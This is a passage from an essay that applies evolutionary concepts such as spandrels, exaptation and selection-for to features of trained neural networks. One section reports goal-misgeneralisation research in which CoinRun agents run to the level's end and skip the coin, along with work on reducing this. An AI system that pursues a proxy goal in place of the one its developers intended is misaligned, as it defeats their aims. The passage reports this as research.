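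These measurements connect the hormones with the anatomy, but they cannot show which trait selection favoured. Gould and Vrba conceded that selection might instead have favoured the genitals for their use in the ceremony, with large body size following as a side effect, though they found this explanation forced. They objected mainly that Kruuk had inferred the genitals' origin from their present use without considering the alternative.

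### The dispute over San Marco

Critics attacked the example that gave spandrels their name. Steadman explains in *The spandrels of San Marco (or rather, the pendentives)* that a spandrel in the ordinary sense is the roughly triangular area between an arch and the rectangular frame around it. It has no important structural role and is a good place for ornament. The curved triangles beneath a dome are properly called pendentives. The engineering historian Robert Mark pointed out in 1996 that pendentives carry the weight of the dome to the columns, and that heavy masonry behind them stops the dome from pushing the columns outwards. Dennett objected that the builders could instead have supported the dome on brackets or on squinches, which are small arches across the corners of the square, so they may have chosen pendentives for some advantage, perhaps even as a surface for mosaics.

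Gould replied in 1997 that he and Lewontin had called only the number and shape of the pendentives byproducts. He argued that both follow from the four arches, whatever function the masonry serves. He also proposed extending the word "spandrel" from flat areas beside an arch to any "spaces left over". Clark and York (2005) reprint his drawings of the flat kind and of the pendentive, which is labelled as a three-dimensional spandrel.

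Both sides are partly right, because they are describing different properties of a pendentive. The masonry is there to hold up the dome, so the critics are right that it is not mere filler. Gould understated this in *The Pattern of Life's History* when he said it was probably a good idea to put some plaster there to keep the rain out. But the load explains only why there is masonry between the arches. It forms four triangles because of how the arches are arranged. Dennett's alternatives are also less plausible than they seem, since according to Steadman brackets and squinches would have worked only for much smaller domes. Even if the builders had a choice of supports, it wouldn't follow that they chose pendentives to make room for four evangelists.

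Steadman calls the engineering details tangential to the biology, which is mostly true. But they show that anyone who calls something a byproduct has to specify which property they mean and what they are taking as given. The triangles are necessary if a large round dome rests on four arches, but the builders could have chosen a different design.

A spandrel can also be useful. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* describes a mathematical model of human evolution in which selection acts directly on the number of mature follicles in the ovaries, and larger brains evolve as a byproduct. Brain size in the model is therefore a spandrel. But when the researchers calculated its total effect on reproduction, larger brains were typically beneficial early on and became slightly harmful only later.

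Gould thought spandrels mattered most in the human brain. Hawks, in *Did human language evolve as a spandrel?*, quotes his comparison of the brain to a small computer that a factory owner buys to keep accounts and issue paychecks. The computer can also analyse measurements of land snails and never lose at tic-tac-toe, though the owner did not buy it for those uses. Gould concluded that most of our mental abilities may likewise be side effects of having such a complicated brain.

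The comparison shows that something built for one job can do many others, but it leaves out the manufacturer. Computer makers deliberately design their machines to run almost any program, so the ability to play tic-tac-toe is accidental only from the factory owner's point of view. We therefore can't use the comparison to determine whether selection favored a general-purpose brain for its own sake or our ancestors' brains became general-purpose as a side effect.

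### Byproducts that selection improves

A more serious objection to these concepts is that useful byproducts rarely stay as they were. If a byproduct helps its owner, selection will favour individuals in which it helps more, and after many generations it will have features that evolved for its new use. It then seems to be an adaptation. Dennett extended this argument in 1995, claiming that every adaptation developed from some earlier structure that had a different use or none, so every adaptation is an exaptation if one goes back far enough, and the distinction is trivial.

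The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar point against Gould in The New York Review of Books in 1997. He argued that natural selection did the co-opting when a snail's ancestors began to use a spandrel, so it was wrong to present spandrels as an alternative to selection. People can co-opt things within a lifetime, as when they rest glasses on their noses, but that takes intelligence, and a theory of the brain is supposed to explain where the intelligence came from. *Just Not So Stories* (2002) goes further, arguing that any effect that contributes to survival and reproduction is an adaptive function, because selection does not depend on what a trait originally did.

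Gould and Vrba had already dealt with part of this. They expected a co-opted structure to need improvement and called the improvements *secondary adaptations*. The basic design of feathers is an exaptation for flight, while later changes that made them better for flying are adaptations. A biologist can therefore say which aspects of the feather existed before flight and which came after, instead of choosing one label for the whole feather. Buss and colleagues agree that selection has to explain such changes, and also why a co-opted trait persists even if its form never changes. But they reject Dennett's conclusion. If feathers first evolved for warmth, that may explain why they still have heat-retaining features that contribute nothing to flight.

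This seems the right answer to Dennett. The labels depend on the period and the use in question, but a biologist can specify both. Knowing that every structure had a predecessor doesn't reveal what the predecessor did, and different hypotheses about its function predict different leftover features. The blindness of selection is irrelevant for a similar reason. It explains why selection can keep a feather for flight without regard to warmth, but not how the feather arose.

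Pinker's objection is stronger against Gould's broader claims. A co-opted spandrel requires selection twice, first to build the trait it came with and then to maintain or improve the spandrel for its new use. Arguing that language began as a spandrel therefore doesn't yet explain why people are so good at it.

### Evidence for a spandrel, and the human chin

Buss and colleagues require evidence for exaptations and byproducts that is as strong as the evidence for adaptations. For an adaptation, they look for signs of special design, such as complexity, efficiency, reliability and a close fit to a particular problem. The hypothesis must also make specific predictions that could fail and explain the known facts better than its rivals do. A proposed exaptation must meet the same standards for its later function, and its supporters must also show what the trait was before and what caused the change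 of use. To show that something is a functionless byproduct, researchers generally have to identify the adaptation it accompanies and explain why the two occur together. For example, the belly button is a byproduct of the umbilical cord because it is where the cord was attached.

By these standards, Buss and colleagues found no adequate case for any of the human traits Gould had listed as spandrels or exaptations, including language, religion, commerce, war, reading and the fine arts. They added that reading and writing are probably too recent for natural selection to have co-opted anything for them. People invented these uses for abilities they already had, just as they use their hands to hold tennis racquets. Explaining the origin of reading therefore requires looking at human motives and culture as well as the evolution of the brain.

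They then list 30 recent discoveries about humans that came from thinking about adaptation, and say they could find none that came from thinking about exaptations or spandrels. This is some evidence that looking for adaptations is productive. It's much weaker evidence about how many traits are adaptations, because psychologists who look for adaptations will naturally make their discoveries about adaptations, and several of the 30 are the authors' own.

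Their standards also require more evidence for an exaptation, which needs a documented earlier state, than for an adaptation, which can be argued from special design. But calling a trait an adaptation is also a claim about its history. The sutures of the mammalian skull suit birth very well, and Darwin had to look at birds and reptiles, which have sutures but hatch from eggs, to see that they did not evolve for it. Both kinds of claim are worth checking against relatives that have the trait but not the supposed need.

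It is hard to tell whether the human chin is a spandrel. *Low internal air space in plants with crassulacean acid metabolism*, a paper that proposes a spandrel in plants, notes that biologists often regard the chin as one because it appears to do nothing for survival. By Lloyd's standard, the lack of a known function is not in itself evidence that a trait is a byproduct. The paper also mentions a positive explanation, that the chin may be left over from the shrinking of our muscles and teeth. Gould and Lewontin's two growth zones, the part of the jaw that holds the teeth and the bone below it, suggest how that could work. If the upper zone shrank more than the lower, the lower edge would stick out as a chin.

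That explanation can be tested. If it is right, the chin should stick out further in fossil and living humans whose tooth-bearing part of the jaw has shrunk more relative to the bone beneath. A rival hypothesis, that the chin strengthens the jaw for chewing, predicts that jaws with larger chins bend less under load. Even if the shrinking explanation is right, it may show only that the chin is a byproduct. The chin is a spandrel in the strict sense only if the teeth and muscles could not have shrunk without leaving one, and it is not obvious why both parts of the jaw couldn't have shrunk together.

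### The light bulb and the radiator

A byproduct can occur regularly and still mislead anyone who tries to explain it. Buss and colleagues illustrate their terms with a light bulb. Its function is to give light, its heat is a byproduct, and small irregularities in the glass are random effects. Elber-Dorozko, in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, imagines a scientist who has never seen a light bulb and notices only that it gives off heat. To explain the heat, the scientist builds a device that produces it equally well, a radiator. Both warm up when connected to electricity, so measurements of the two may correlate. But the scientist has missed how the bulb produces heat. Current passes through a thin filament inside a glass container because that arrangement gives light, and nobody looking for the best source of heat would arrive at it.

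Elber-Dorozko criticises a common method in neuroscience, in which researchers train an artificial network to do something that brains do, such as recognising objects, and then compare its activity with recordings from brains. In one well-known study from 2014, the activity of a network trained only to classify images predicted about 48.5 per cent of the variation in the responses of individual neurons in a monkey's visual system. One common explanation is that evolution and learning optimised the brain for a similar task, so it arrived at a similar solution. That explanation fails if the ability is a side effect of something else. Human brains can play chess but did not evolve for it, so Elber-Dorozko thinks it would be astonishing if they worked like a program designed only to play chess.

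Elber-Dorozko accepts that systems with different histories may do a task in the same way, and treats history as one piece of evidence about how a system works. But the example shows that we can't infer from a system doing X reliably that it works the way a good device for X would. The sound of a heartbeat shows why someone might make that inference. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* points out that the sound has an intricate structure and predicts both heart activity and physical exertion. Someone who knew nothing else might conclude that it helps the heart to work, although it is only a byproduct of blood flow.

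One could tell whether the bulb is for light or for heat by looking at what happens when engineers improve it. An LED gives the same light with much less heat, and people bought LEDs for that reason. LEDs also show that the heat came from making light with a hot filament and was not a necessary consequence of electric light in general.

### The terms applied to a trained network

These terms can be applied to a trained network if we assume for now that lowering the loss corresponds to reproductive success. A feature is then an adaptation if gradient descent built it because its effects on the network's predictions lowered the loss. Ablating the feature in the finished network can show only its present use. Repeating the training while blocking the part of the training signal that rewards those effects would give better evidence. If the rest of the network learns normally but the feature no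 longer forms, it probably formed originally because of that reward.

A spandrel is a feature that a network must have, given its architecture and the other things it has learned. It should appear in every training run that produces those other things, even when the experimenter removes any reward for the feature itself. It should disappear when the experimenter changes the structure thought to force it. If some runs produce the same abilities without the feature, it may still be a byproduct, but it is not a spandrel. Testing for a spandrel in the Othello model would mean finding out whether a network could learn to represent the squares that matter for the next move without also representing the others.

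If a feature is an exaptation, it should appear in checkpoints before the network uses it for the task in question, and removing it should harm that task only in later checkpoints. This could happen when reinforcement learning draws on something the model learned in pretraining. If the later training also changes the feature to serve the new task better, those changes are secondary adaptations, and comparing checkpoints from before and after that training should reveal them.

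A vestige would show the opposite order. Removing the feature would raise the loss at an early checkpoint but not at a late one, even though a probe could still detect it there. Random mutations do not accumulate in a network's weights, so an unused feature need not decay as an unused organ does. It may remain until other changes to the weights overwrite it.

Finally, a random effect should vary between runs that differ only in their random starting weights, and it should make no difference to the loss at any point in training. Variation between runs doesn't by itself show that an effect is random. Two networks may solve the same problem in different ways, as *Cerion* snails produce thick white shells in different ways, and each solution may exist because it lowered the loss.

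## Selection of a feature and selection for a feature

Blocking one part of the training signal works as a test only if an experimenter can separate that part from the rest. Often two properties occur together in every example a model sees, just as two traits may occur together in every member of a population, and it is then hard to say which of them training or selection favoured. Philosophers of biology have argued about this problem since the 1980s, and it can arise even in a model with only two inputs.

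### Sober's sorting toy

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy made of a closed cylinder with several discs stacked inside. Each disc has holes in it, and the holes get smaller from the top disc to the bottom one. The cylinder also contains balls of three sizes. All the largest balls are red, all the middle-sized ones are yellow and all the smallest are green. When a child shakes the cylinder, the green balls end up at the bottom, so there has been selection *of* green balls. But they reached the bottom because they were small, so there was selection *for* smallness and not for greenness.

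In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) repeats the definition that there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms there to reproduce more successfully. Selection of a trait requires only that organisms with the trait do better on average than those without it, for whatever reason. If animals with hearts replace animals without them, pumping blood and making a thumping noise both spread, but presumably there was selection only for the pumping.

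A harmful trait can spread in the same way. Sober (2000), in *Philosophy of Biology*, imagines zebras that are either fast or slow, and either resistant or vulnerable to a disease, with these levels of fitness:

| | Resistant | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 3 |
| Slow | 2 | 1 |

Resistance is an advantage at either speed. But suppose that every fast zebra is vulnerable (a 3) and every slow one is resistant (a 2). The fast zebras then take over in spite of their vulnerability, which spreads along with speed. Real populations contain such links, because one gene can have two effects and because neighbouring genes on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. In female fruit flies, for example, laying many eggs early in life goes with laying fewer later.

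Sober asks readers to apply the distinction to a disagreement between Darwin and Wallace. Wallace thought natural selection could not explain musical ability or a talent for scientific ideas, since neither would have helped our ancestors survive. Darwin answered that these abilities came along with others that did help. In Sober's terms, Darwin held that there was selection of musical ability but selection for something more practical.

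The usual argument for the objective-first reading is that training succeeded, so the feature is useful. This establishes at most that there was selection of the feature. Selection for the feature is a further claim about causes, and it can be badly wrong, as the example of the vulnerable zebras shows.

### Fodor's challenge

The philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor accepted that the two notions differ, but he denied that the theory of natural selection can legitimately use the causal one. His example in *Against Darwinism* is frogs that snap at flies. Where these frogs live, nearly all the small black things in the air are flies, so a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black things catch the same meals and leave the same number of offspring. Fodor asks whether the selection was for snapping at flies or for snapping at small black things.

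His argument, with its steps separated a little more than he separates them, runs like this:

1. To explain traits by natural selection, a biologist has to be able to say what the selection was for.
2. If two traits always occur together, the difference between selection for one and selection for the other depends on what would have happened if they had come apart. In the frog's case, this means asking which frogs would have thrived if most of the small black things had been airgun pellets.
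3. Only two things could settle what would have happened: the intentions of someone who does the selecting, or a law about which traits win against which.
4. In nature, nobody does the selecting.
5. There are no such laws.

Fodor concludes that natural selection cannot explain how traits are distributed in populations.

Fodor illustrates the role of intentions with a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also happen to have elaborate roots. But she is selecting for price, because that is what she has in mind, and if buyers began to prefer plants with short roots, she would breed those. In *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, a popular version of the argument published in the London Review of Books, Fodor says the same of San Marco. Somebody designed the church and wanted the arches to hold up the dome, which settles what the arches were for. If cathedrals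 grew in the wild, there would be no designer whose intentions could settle this. Popular writers attribute such intentions to Mother Nature or selfish genes, but Mother Nature does not exist and genes have no intentions.

Fodor argues against laws of selection on the grounds that a trait's value depends heavily on its surroundings. Being green helps an animal on a green background, and being large helps against some predators but hinders escape from others. The world is full of both large and small animals, so Fodor sees no reason to treat either size as an exception to a general rule. He compares winning by selection to getting rich. Some people inherit money and others rob travellers, so nobody expects a general theory of how to get rich.

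Fodor and his critics also disagreed about how much his argument was meant to prove. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, pointed out that if its premises are true, no statement of the form "there was selection for this trait" can be true, including the statement that there was selection for DDT resistance in agricultural pests. The cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini later joined Fodor in writing a book-length version of the argument. Replying to critics in *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2010) called it "preposterous" to deny that there is a fact about which trait causes success. They argued that natural selection cannot respond to that fact. Scientists can run experiments and look inside things, but selection responds only to correlations between traits and success, and two traits that always occur together correlate with success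 equally well.

### Telling causes apart by intervention

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini agree that serving whisky and ice separately can show which one makes people tipsy. Sober answers that biologists use the same method. They could stop hearts from pumping but keep the noise, or muffle the noise but keep the pumping, and see how the animals fare. If two genes always occur together in the wild, researchers can disable each one separately and then both in a laboratory. Selection for a trait just *is* the trait's causing reproductive success, so anyone who accepts these methods for whisky must also accept them for hearts. In *Misunderstanding Darwin* (2010), Ned Block and Philip Kitcher similarly reply that correlated traits can differ in what they cause, and that scientists can find out which one matters without first having a general theory of selection. Fodor had also asked whether polar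 bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings. Those traits are easy to separate too, because a white bear on dark rock doesn't match its surroundings.

The toy has no mind, yet its holes let small balls through whatever their colour. This answers the obvious objection that experimenters have minds and selection doesn't. Fodor concedes the point in a note to his own paper, where he remembers the balls as round and square marbles and says that the machine's structure settles which property it sorts by. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature should not settle it in the same way. This seems to refute the premise that only a mind or a law could settle it. Fodor adds that the toy involves no competition and would treat a single marble just as it treats a hundred. That may be a reason to doubt that the toy is a good model of natural selection, but it doesn't affect the point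 about mindless sorting.

Sober also thinks there are laws of the kind Fodor wanted, though biologists call them models. One comes from Fisher's work on the sex ratio. Every offspring has one mother and one father. If 60 males and 40 females produce 120 young, the average male has two and the average female three, so parents of daughters can expect more grandchildren. Whenever males are in excess, mating is random, and sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, there will be selection for producing daughters. This holds for populations that never existed as well as for real ones. Some philosophers would refuse to call it a law because it is a piece of mathematics. Sober accepts either classification, since either there are laws of selection or something other than a law can determine what would have happened.

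Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also argue that if "selection for a trait" simply means that the trait causes success, then selection for it cannot explain anything, just as John's being a bachelor cannot explain his being an unmarried man. But biologists want to explain why the trait is now common. They can explain this by saying that the trait caused earlier animals to leave more offspring and that the offspring inherited it, and nothing in that explanation is true by definition.

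Experiments on living animals show which trait helps now, but a biologist has to argue separately that it also helped in the past.

### The frog's fly and the bank's credit score

Intervention does less to settle what the frog is snapping *at*. If a frog snapped at pellets flicked past it, that would show that being small, dark and in motion triggers the response. If frogs starved when an experimenter removed the nutritional value of everything they caught, that would show that snapping helped frogs survive because the small dark things were usually food. These facts concern different links in one causal chain, and being a fly, rather than another edible insect of the same size, may not have mattered at either link.

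Even with all of that known, people could still disagree about whether the frog has a fly detector, a food detector or a detector of small dark moving things. More experiments of the same kind won't help, because each description fits the causal facts. Philosophers' theories of function try to settle this by specifying which link in the causal chain determines the function. So Sober's reply defeats the claim that nothing distinguishes the causes of success from the features that merely accompany them, but it allows several true answers to "What was it for?"

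Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, raise a similar question about a neural network. In their example, a bank's network, SmartCredit, takes in an applicant's financial and social media history and returns the number 550. The applicant asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The designers had trained the network on millions of old cases, calculating an error by comparing each output with the score a human assessor had given. Given different training data, the same network could have ended up estimating people's political affiliation.

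Here the training was for agreement with the assessors, as an imagined intervention makes clear. If someone had altered the assessors' scores and left the applicants alone, the error would have changed and the network would have learned something different. If the applicants had been more or less reliable than the assessors believed, but the recorded scores had stayed the same, the training would have gone exactly as before. Whether the number can be called a measure of creditworthiness depends on whether the assessors were right, or on what the bank uses it for.

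### Different insides, same behaviour

In Fodor's cases a single animal has both traits, but a related problem arises when two animals do the same thing by different means. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015), in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, imagine two versions of a foraging strategy that look identical from outside, although the animals' brains compute them with different algorithms. They argue that natural selection would favour neither version, since only the external effects make a difference to survival. However, they note that if one algorithm uses less energy than the other, selection will favour it.

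They use this to question the assumption that consciousness must have evolved for some purpose. People have suggested that it is for learning, reasoning or voluntary action, but these seem possible without it, and a conscious animal and an unconscious one that behaved identically would do equally well. Consciousness might then be an accident, or a byproduct of complex brains, as the blind spot is a byproduct of the way nerve fibres leave the eye. That conclusion depends on whether an unconscious animal could do everything a conscious one does without needing more resources. This is much harder to establish for whole animals than for two foraging algorithms.

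No intervention will reveal selection for one foraging algorithm over the other, because the two are assumed to be equally successful. If both arose in one population, chance would determine which one prevailed. There could still be selection for foraging well, which would explain why the organisms forage well but not why they use one algorithm rather than the other.

A neural network's loss likewise depends only on its outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on every training example have the same loss, however they work inside. (Many developers add a penalty for large weights, which corresponds to the foragers' energy use.) But gradient descent adjusts a single network step by step, whereas selection acts on differences between whole foragers. Each adjustment depends on the weights and inputs at that step, so training can favour one internal arrangement over another that would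 have had the same loss.

### Two inputs that always agree

A model with two weights is enough to show this. It receives two numbers, x1 and x2, and computes

prediction = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2

The target is a number y, and the loss is the squared error:

loss = (prediction − y)²

In all the training data, y equals x1 and x2 equals 3 times x1. The prediction is therefore always (w1 + 3 × w2) times x1, and the loss is zero whenever

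w1 + 3 × w2 = 1

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. The model could rely on x1 alone, with w1 = 1 and w2 = 0, or on x2 alone, with w1 = 0 and w2 = 1/3.

Both weights start at zero, and the example has x1 = 1, so x2 = 3 and y = 1. The prediction is 0, which is too low by 1. The slope of the loss for each weight is twice the error times that weight's input, which gives −2 for w1 and −6 for w2. With a step size of 0.01, the weights move to 0.02 and 0.06, and the prediction rises to 0.2. The next step moves them to 0.036 and 0.108, and the prediction rises to 0.36. At every step w2 moves three times as far as w1 because its input is three times as large, so w2 is always three times w1. The weights settle when the prediction reaches 1, which means w1 + 9 × w1 = 1, so w1 = 0.1 and w2 = 0.3.

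When both inputs are 1, x1 now contributes 0.1 to the prediction and x2 contributes 0.9. The model fits its training data perfectly. But if someone sets x1 to 1 and x2 to 0, the model outputs 0.1, while a person who thinks of the target as x1 would expect 1.

The scale of the inputs, not the objective, determined how much each contributed to the output. If x2 had been recorded in units nine times as large, so that it equalled a third of x1, the same procedure would have ended at w1 = 0.9 and w2 = 0.3, and x2 would have contributed only 10 per cent of the output. The starting weights matter too. A model that begins with w1 = 1 and w2 = 0 already has zero loss, so training will not change its weights.

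Sober's question still has an answer here. In the original run, nine tenths of the improvement in the prediction came through w2, so reliance on x2 lowered the loss more than reliance on x1 did. Reliance on x2 wasn't necessary, though. If the experimenter holds w2 at zero throughout training, w1 rises to 1 and the loss still reaches zero. Anyone who knows the scale of the inputs and the starting weights can work all of this out. The objective alone is enough to work out that w1 + 3 × w2 will end up close to 1, but not how much each weight will contribute to that sum.

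### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, gives the best-known demonstration of the same problem in a larger model. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and receives a reward for reaching a coin. A program generates a wide variety of levels, but in training the coin always lay at the right-hand end. When the researchers tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still dealt competently with the obstacles, but they generally ran to the right-hand end and often passed the coin on the way. The researchers used the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases like this, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its developers intended.

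CoinRun is a good test of Fodor's argument because its training had both of the things he said nature lacks. It had a mind, since the developers intended the agent to get the coin, and something like a law, since the game's reward rule covers every possible level, including those where the coin lies in the middle. By both standards, the training was for getting the coin. Yet neither the intention nor the unused part of the rule was an input to the gradient. The computer calculated each change to the weights from levels the agent had actually played, where running to the end and getting the coin earned the same reward. Fodor was right that a breeder's intentions determine what the breeder is selecting for, but they don't determine what the process produces.

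When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often at test. The two-input model shows why this can work and can be slow. Suppose that x2 is 0 in 2 per cent of the examples while y still equals x1. Now only w1 = 1 and w2 = 0 gives zero loss, so the loss depends on which input the model uses. But gradient descent first moves close to the old solution, which brings the average loss down from 1 to about 0.016 (for x1 = 1). It then corrects the remaining error more than 500 times as slowly. A developer who stopped training when the loss looked low would have a model that still relied mostly on x2.

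In another of the 2022 experiments, agents in a maze had to choose between an object that shared the colour of their training goal and one that shared its shape, and they tended to choose the one that shared its colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them over more than 10 million episodes. They found that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one particular colour channel of the image, which is narrower than learning to seek the goal's colour. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and repeating the same training with a different random seed could change the preference. An agent could earn the reward without using the experimenters' categories of colour and shape as a person would.

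More recent work has looked for training objectives that make this less likely. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues compared the usual objective, maximising average reward over the training levels, with minimising the agent's worst *regret*, the gap between the reward it gets on a level and the most it could have got there. Under the usual objective, if levels that separate the intended goal from a substitute are rare, an agent can pursue the substitute and still come close to the best possible average, much as the two-input model reaches a low loss while relying on x2. Under the alternative, the agent does badly if the substitute fails on even one kind of level, however rare. The researchers proved that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately achieves the usual objective but not when it approximately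 achieves the alternative. In their experiments in small grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust to goal misgeneralisation than ordinary training, though they did not always find the policy that minimises the worst regret. The proof also requires that the training can draw on levels that separate the two goals. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every available level, an agent that simply runs to that end has zero regret.

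## Whether gradient descent is a selection process

Calling a feature of a network an adaptation, a spandrel or a vestige assumes that lowering the loss corresponds to reproductive success. Some researchers think the correspondence is close enough for training to count as a form of selection. Others argue that training adjusts a single model, so there is nothing to select from. The answer affects the objective-first reading, because "this feature exists because it lowered the loss" is based on "this trait exists because it helped earlier animals reproduce". If training is not selection, explaining features by their effect on the loss needs some other support.

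### Selection as a step up a slope

The best argument that training resembles selection is a short calculation. Suppose a parent has a list of numerical traits w, which could be the weights of a network. It has a very large number of offspring, and each differs from it by a random amount ε. These amounts follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve centred on zero, with the same variance s² for every trait. Each offspring then reproduces in proportion to its fitness f. If we count each offspring by how much it reproduces, the average has moved away from the parent by

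average shift = E[ε × f(w + ε)] / E[f(w + ε)]

where E stands for the average over all the offspring. When s is small, the fitness of an offspring is close to f(w) + ε · ∇f(w). Here ∇f(w) is the gradient, a list of how steeply fitness rises with each trait. In the top half of the fraction, the part with f(w) averages to zero because random changes in opposite directions cancel out, and the rest averages to s² × ∇f(w). The bottom half is about f(w). So

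average shift ≈ s² × ∇f(w) / f(w) = s² × ∇ log f(w)

Suppose fitness depends on the loss L as f = exp(−L), so that a lower loss means more offspring. Then log f is −L, and the average shift is −s² × ∇L(w), which is one step of plain gradient descent with a step size of s².

In the model with two inputs that always agree, both weights started at zero, and the first step of gradient descent moved them to 0.02 and 0.06. If a huge population of such models had weights scattered around zero with a variance of 0.01, one round of selection would move the average weights to about 0.017 and 0.05. This step is a little shorter because the scatter is not quite small enough for the approximation, but it has the same direction, with the weight on the second input growing three times as much as the weight on the first.

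*Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) derives a similar result even for a population whose members are all alike until a mutant takes over. In its model, harmful mutants never spread, and favourable ones spread with a probability of twice their advantage. If mutations follow a Gaussian distribution, the expected change is the gradient of fitness multiplied by the covariance of the mutations (how much each trait varies and which traits vary together). A population therefore changes most where mutation supplies the most variation. Plain gradient descent corresponds to the special case in which every trait varies equally and independently.

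*Direct From Darwin* (2026) allows the environment to change as well. Each generation faces a somewhat different fitness landscape, and the average genotype of a lineage takes a step uphill on it. Over time these steps add up to movement in the average direction of increasing log-fitness. Training is similar because each batch of text gives a slightly different loss, hence the name of the usual procedure, *stochastic* gradient descent. The derivation also corrects for how widely the population varies, which accounts for the shorter step in the example above.

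The match between evolution and gradient descent requires that mutations are small and that the population stays in one cluster. The simplest versions also require that an organism's fitness depends only on its own traits. In real evolution, the value of a trait often depends on how common it is, populations split into species, animals learn during their lives, and genes in the same body can work against each other. The match is also looser than "equivalent" suggests. Under other rules for turning fitness into offspring, the average step still points uphill but has a different length, and its random error has a different pattern from the error that comes from sampling batches of text. A population scattered over the loss landscape of a large network would probably split into groups heading for different solutions, while a training run follows only one path.

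These omissions would be serious for predicting the long-run course of training from the history of life. They matter less for explaining a single feature. That explanation requires changes to follow the local slope of success, and the calculation establishes that they do in both processes.

### One model and no rivals

However, following a slope is not enough to make a process selection. A ball rolling slowly through honey down the side of a bowl moves at a speed proportional to the slope, so nearly the same equation describes it, but its motion involves no selection. Two processes can have the same average path and still differ in what produces it. In the imagined population, the average moved because offspring were produced and the more successful ones left more descendants. In gradient descent, the computer works out the slope by calculus without producing any offspring. There is one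 model before the step and one after it, and no variants compete or die.

Gradient descent also doesn't count as selection under Lewontin's three conditions. The model after a step resembles the model before it, which is a kind of heredity, but there are no individuals that differ from one another or reproduce at different rates.

The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, nevertheless argue that training is a kind of very fast evolution. Language models pick up grammar from text alone, and some researchers infer that children could do so too, without any inborn grammar. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro want to block this inference, which fails if training is more like the evolution of a species than the learning of an individual. They take the population to be the space of all possible weight settings, and each gradient step to be a small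 mutation.

Almost none of those settings ever exists, though, so they cannot leave more or fewer descendants. The paper's own definition of evolution also requires blind variation, and gradient steps are not blind. The authors do say that the "survival" and "death" of models are their own metaphors. Their point about children may not need the comparison with evolution. By their estimate, a person would have to read for about 2,855 years to get through the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which is a good reason to doubt that training resembles childhood.

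*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) claims more cautiously that stochastic gradient descent performs cumulative selection on the parameters, with many small improvements building on one another. It acknowledges the objection that the gradient biases the variation, so it is not completely random. This objection is more serious than it may seem, because in Darwin's theory variation arises without regard to what would be useful, and selection is needed to explain why the results are useful. In gradient descent, the direction of each change already reflects what would help, leaving nothing for selection to explain.

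Literal selection does occur around training, when developers try several architectures and settings and keep the ones that score best. But they choose among a small number of whole models, which is far too little selection to explain the thousands of features inside any one of them.

### Functions without natural selection

Even if training is not selection, the parts of a trained model might still have functions. According to the *selected-effects* theory in philosophy of biology, a part's function is what earlier parts of its kind did that explains why the part is there. The heart's function is to pump because pumping is why animals have hearts. The theory also explains how a part can malfunction, since a heart that fails to pump still has the history that gives it that function.

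Garson, in *How to be a function pluralist*, contrasts this with another use of the word. A 2014 study of the function of zebra stripes sought to explain why zebras have them, and proposed that they deter biting flies. A 2015 study of the eyespots on butterfly wings examined only how eyespots help butterflies survive now. Ablating a finished model addresses the second kind of question, while the objective-first reading addresses the first.

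Garson argues that processes other than natural selection can also create functions of the historical kind. He requires only a population whose members differ, and in which some reproduce or persist better than others because of those differences. Connections between neurons are one of his examples. Experiments in the 1960s showed that if a kitten is blind in one eye from birth, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. The connections from the working eye are more active and displace the rest. Disuse alone does not explain the loss, because a kitten raised in the dark uses neither eye but keeps the normal connections to both. The surviving connections therefore won a competition, and Garson says they have the function of transmitting visual information because that is why they are still there.

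Something a little like this happens in the two-input model, where the first weight stays small only because the second grows faster and removes most of the error. On a generous reading, the weights of a single network are therefore a population in Garson's sense. But the first weight doesn't disappear, and it still contributes a tenth of the total.

Another of Garson's examples separates the stages of training more clearly. In the 1950s the immunologist Niels Jerne proposed that the body makes a vast number of different antibodies and then multiplies those that happen to fit an invader. According to earlier "instructionist" theories, the invader presses its shape onto a pliable antibody. Pretraining resembles instruction, because the training text supplies the correct next token and the calculation moves the weights towards it without the model having to try any wrong ones. Reinforcement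 learning is closer to selection, because the model tries several answers to one problem and training favours the better ones. Those answers form a population of rivals, although training changes the weights rather than the answers.

If Garson's condition is right, reinforcement learning can create functions more easily than pretraining can. But he adds that antibodies could have functions even if the instructionists had been right. These would be *derived* functions, which a thing gets from the purpose of the mechanism that made it. The parts of a pretrained model might have derived functions too, since developers built the training procedure to reduce errors.

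The philosopher Nicholas Shea's account would give functions to both stages directly. According to *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022), Shea lists particular processes that create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. He uses a list because not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. For example, a leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it produces complex systems that reliably bring about certain outcomes.

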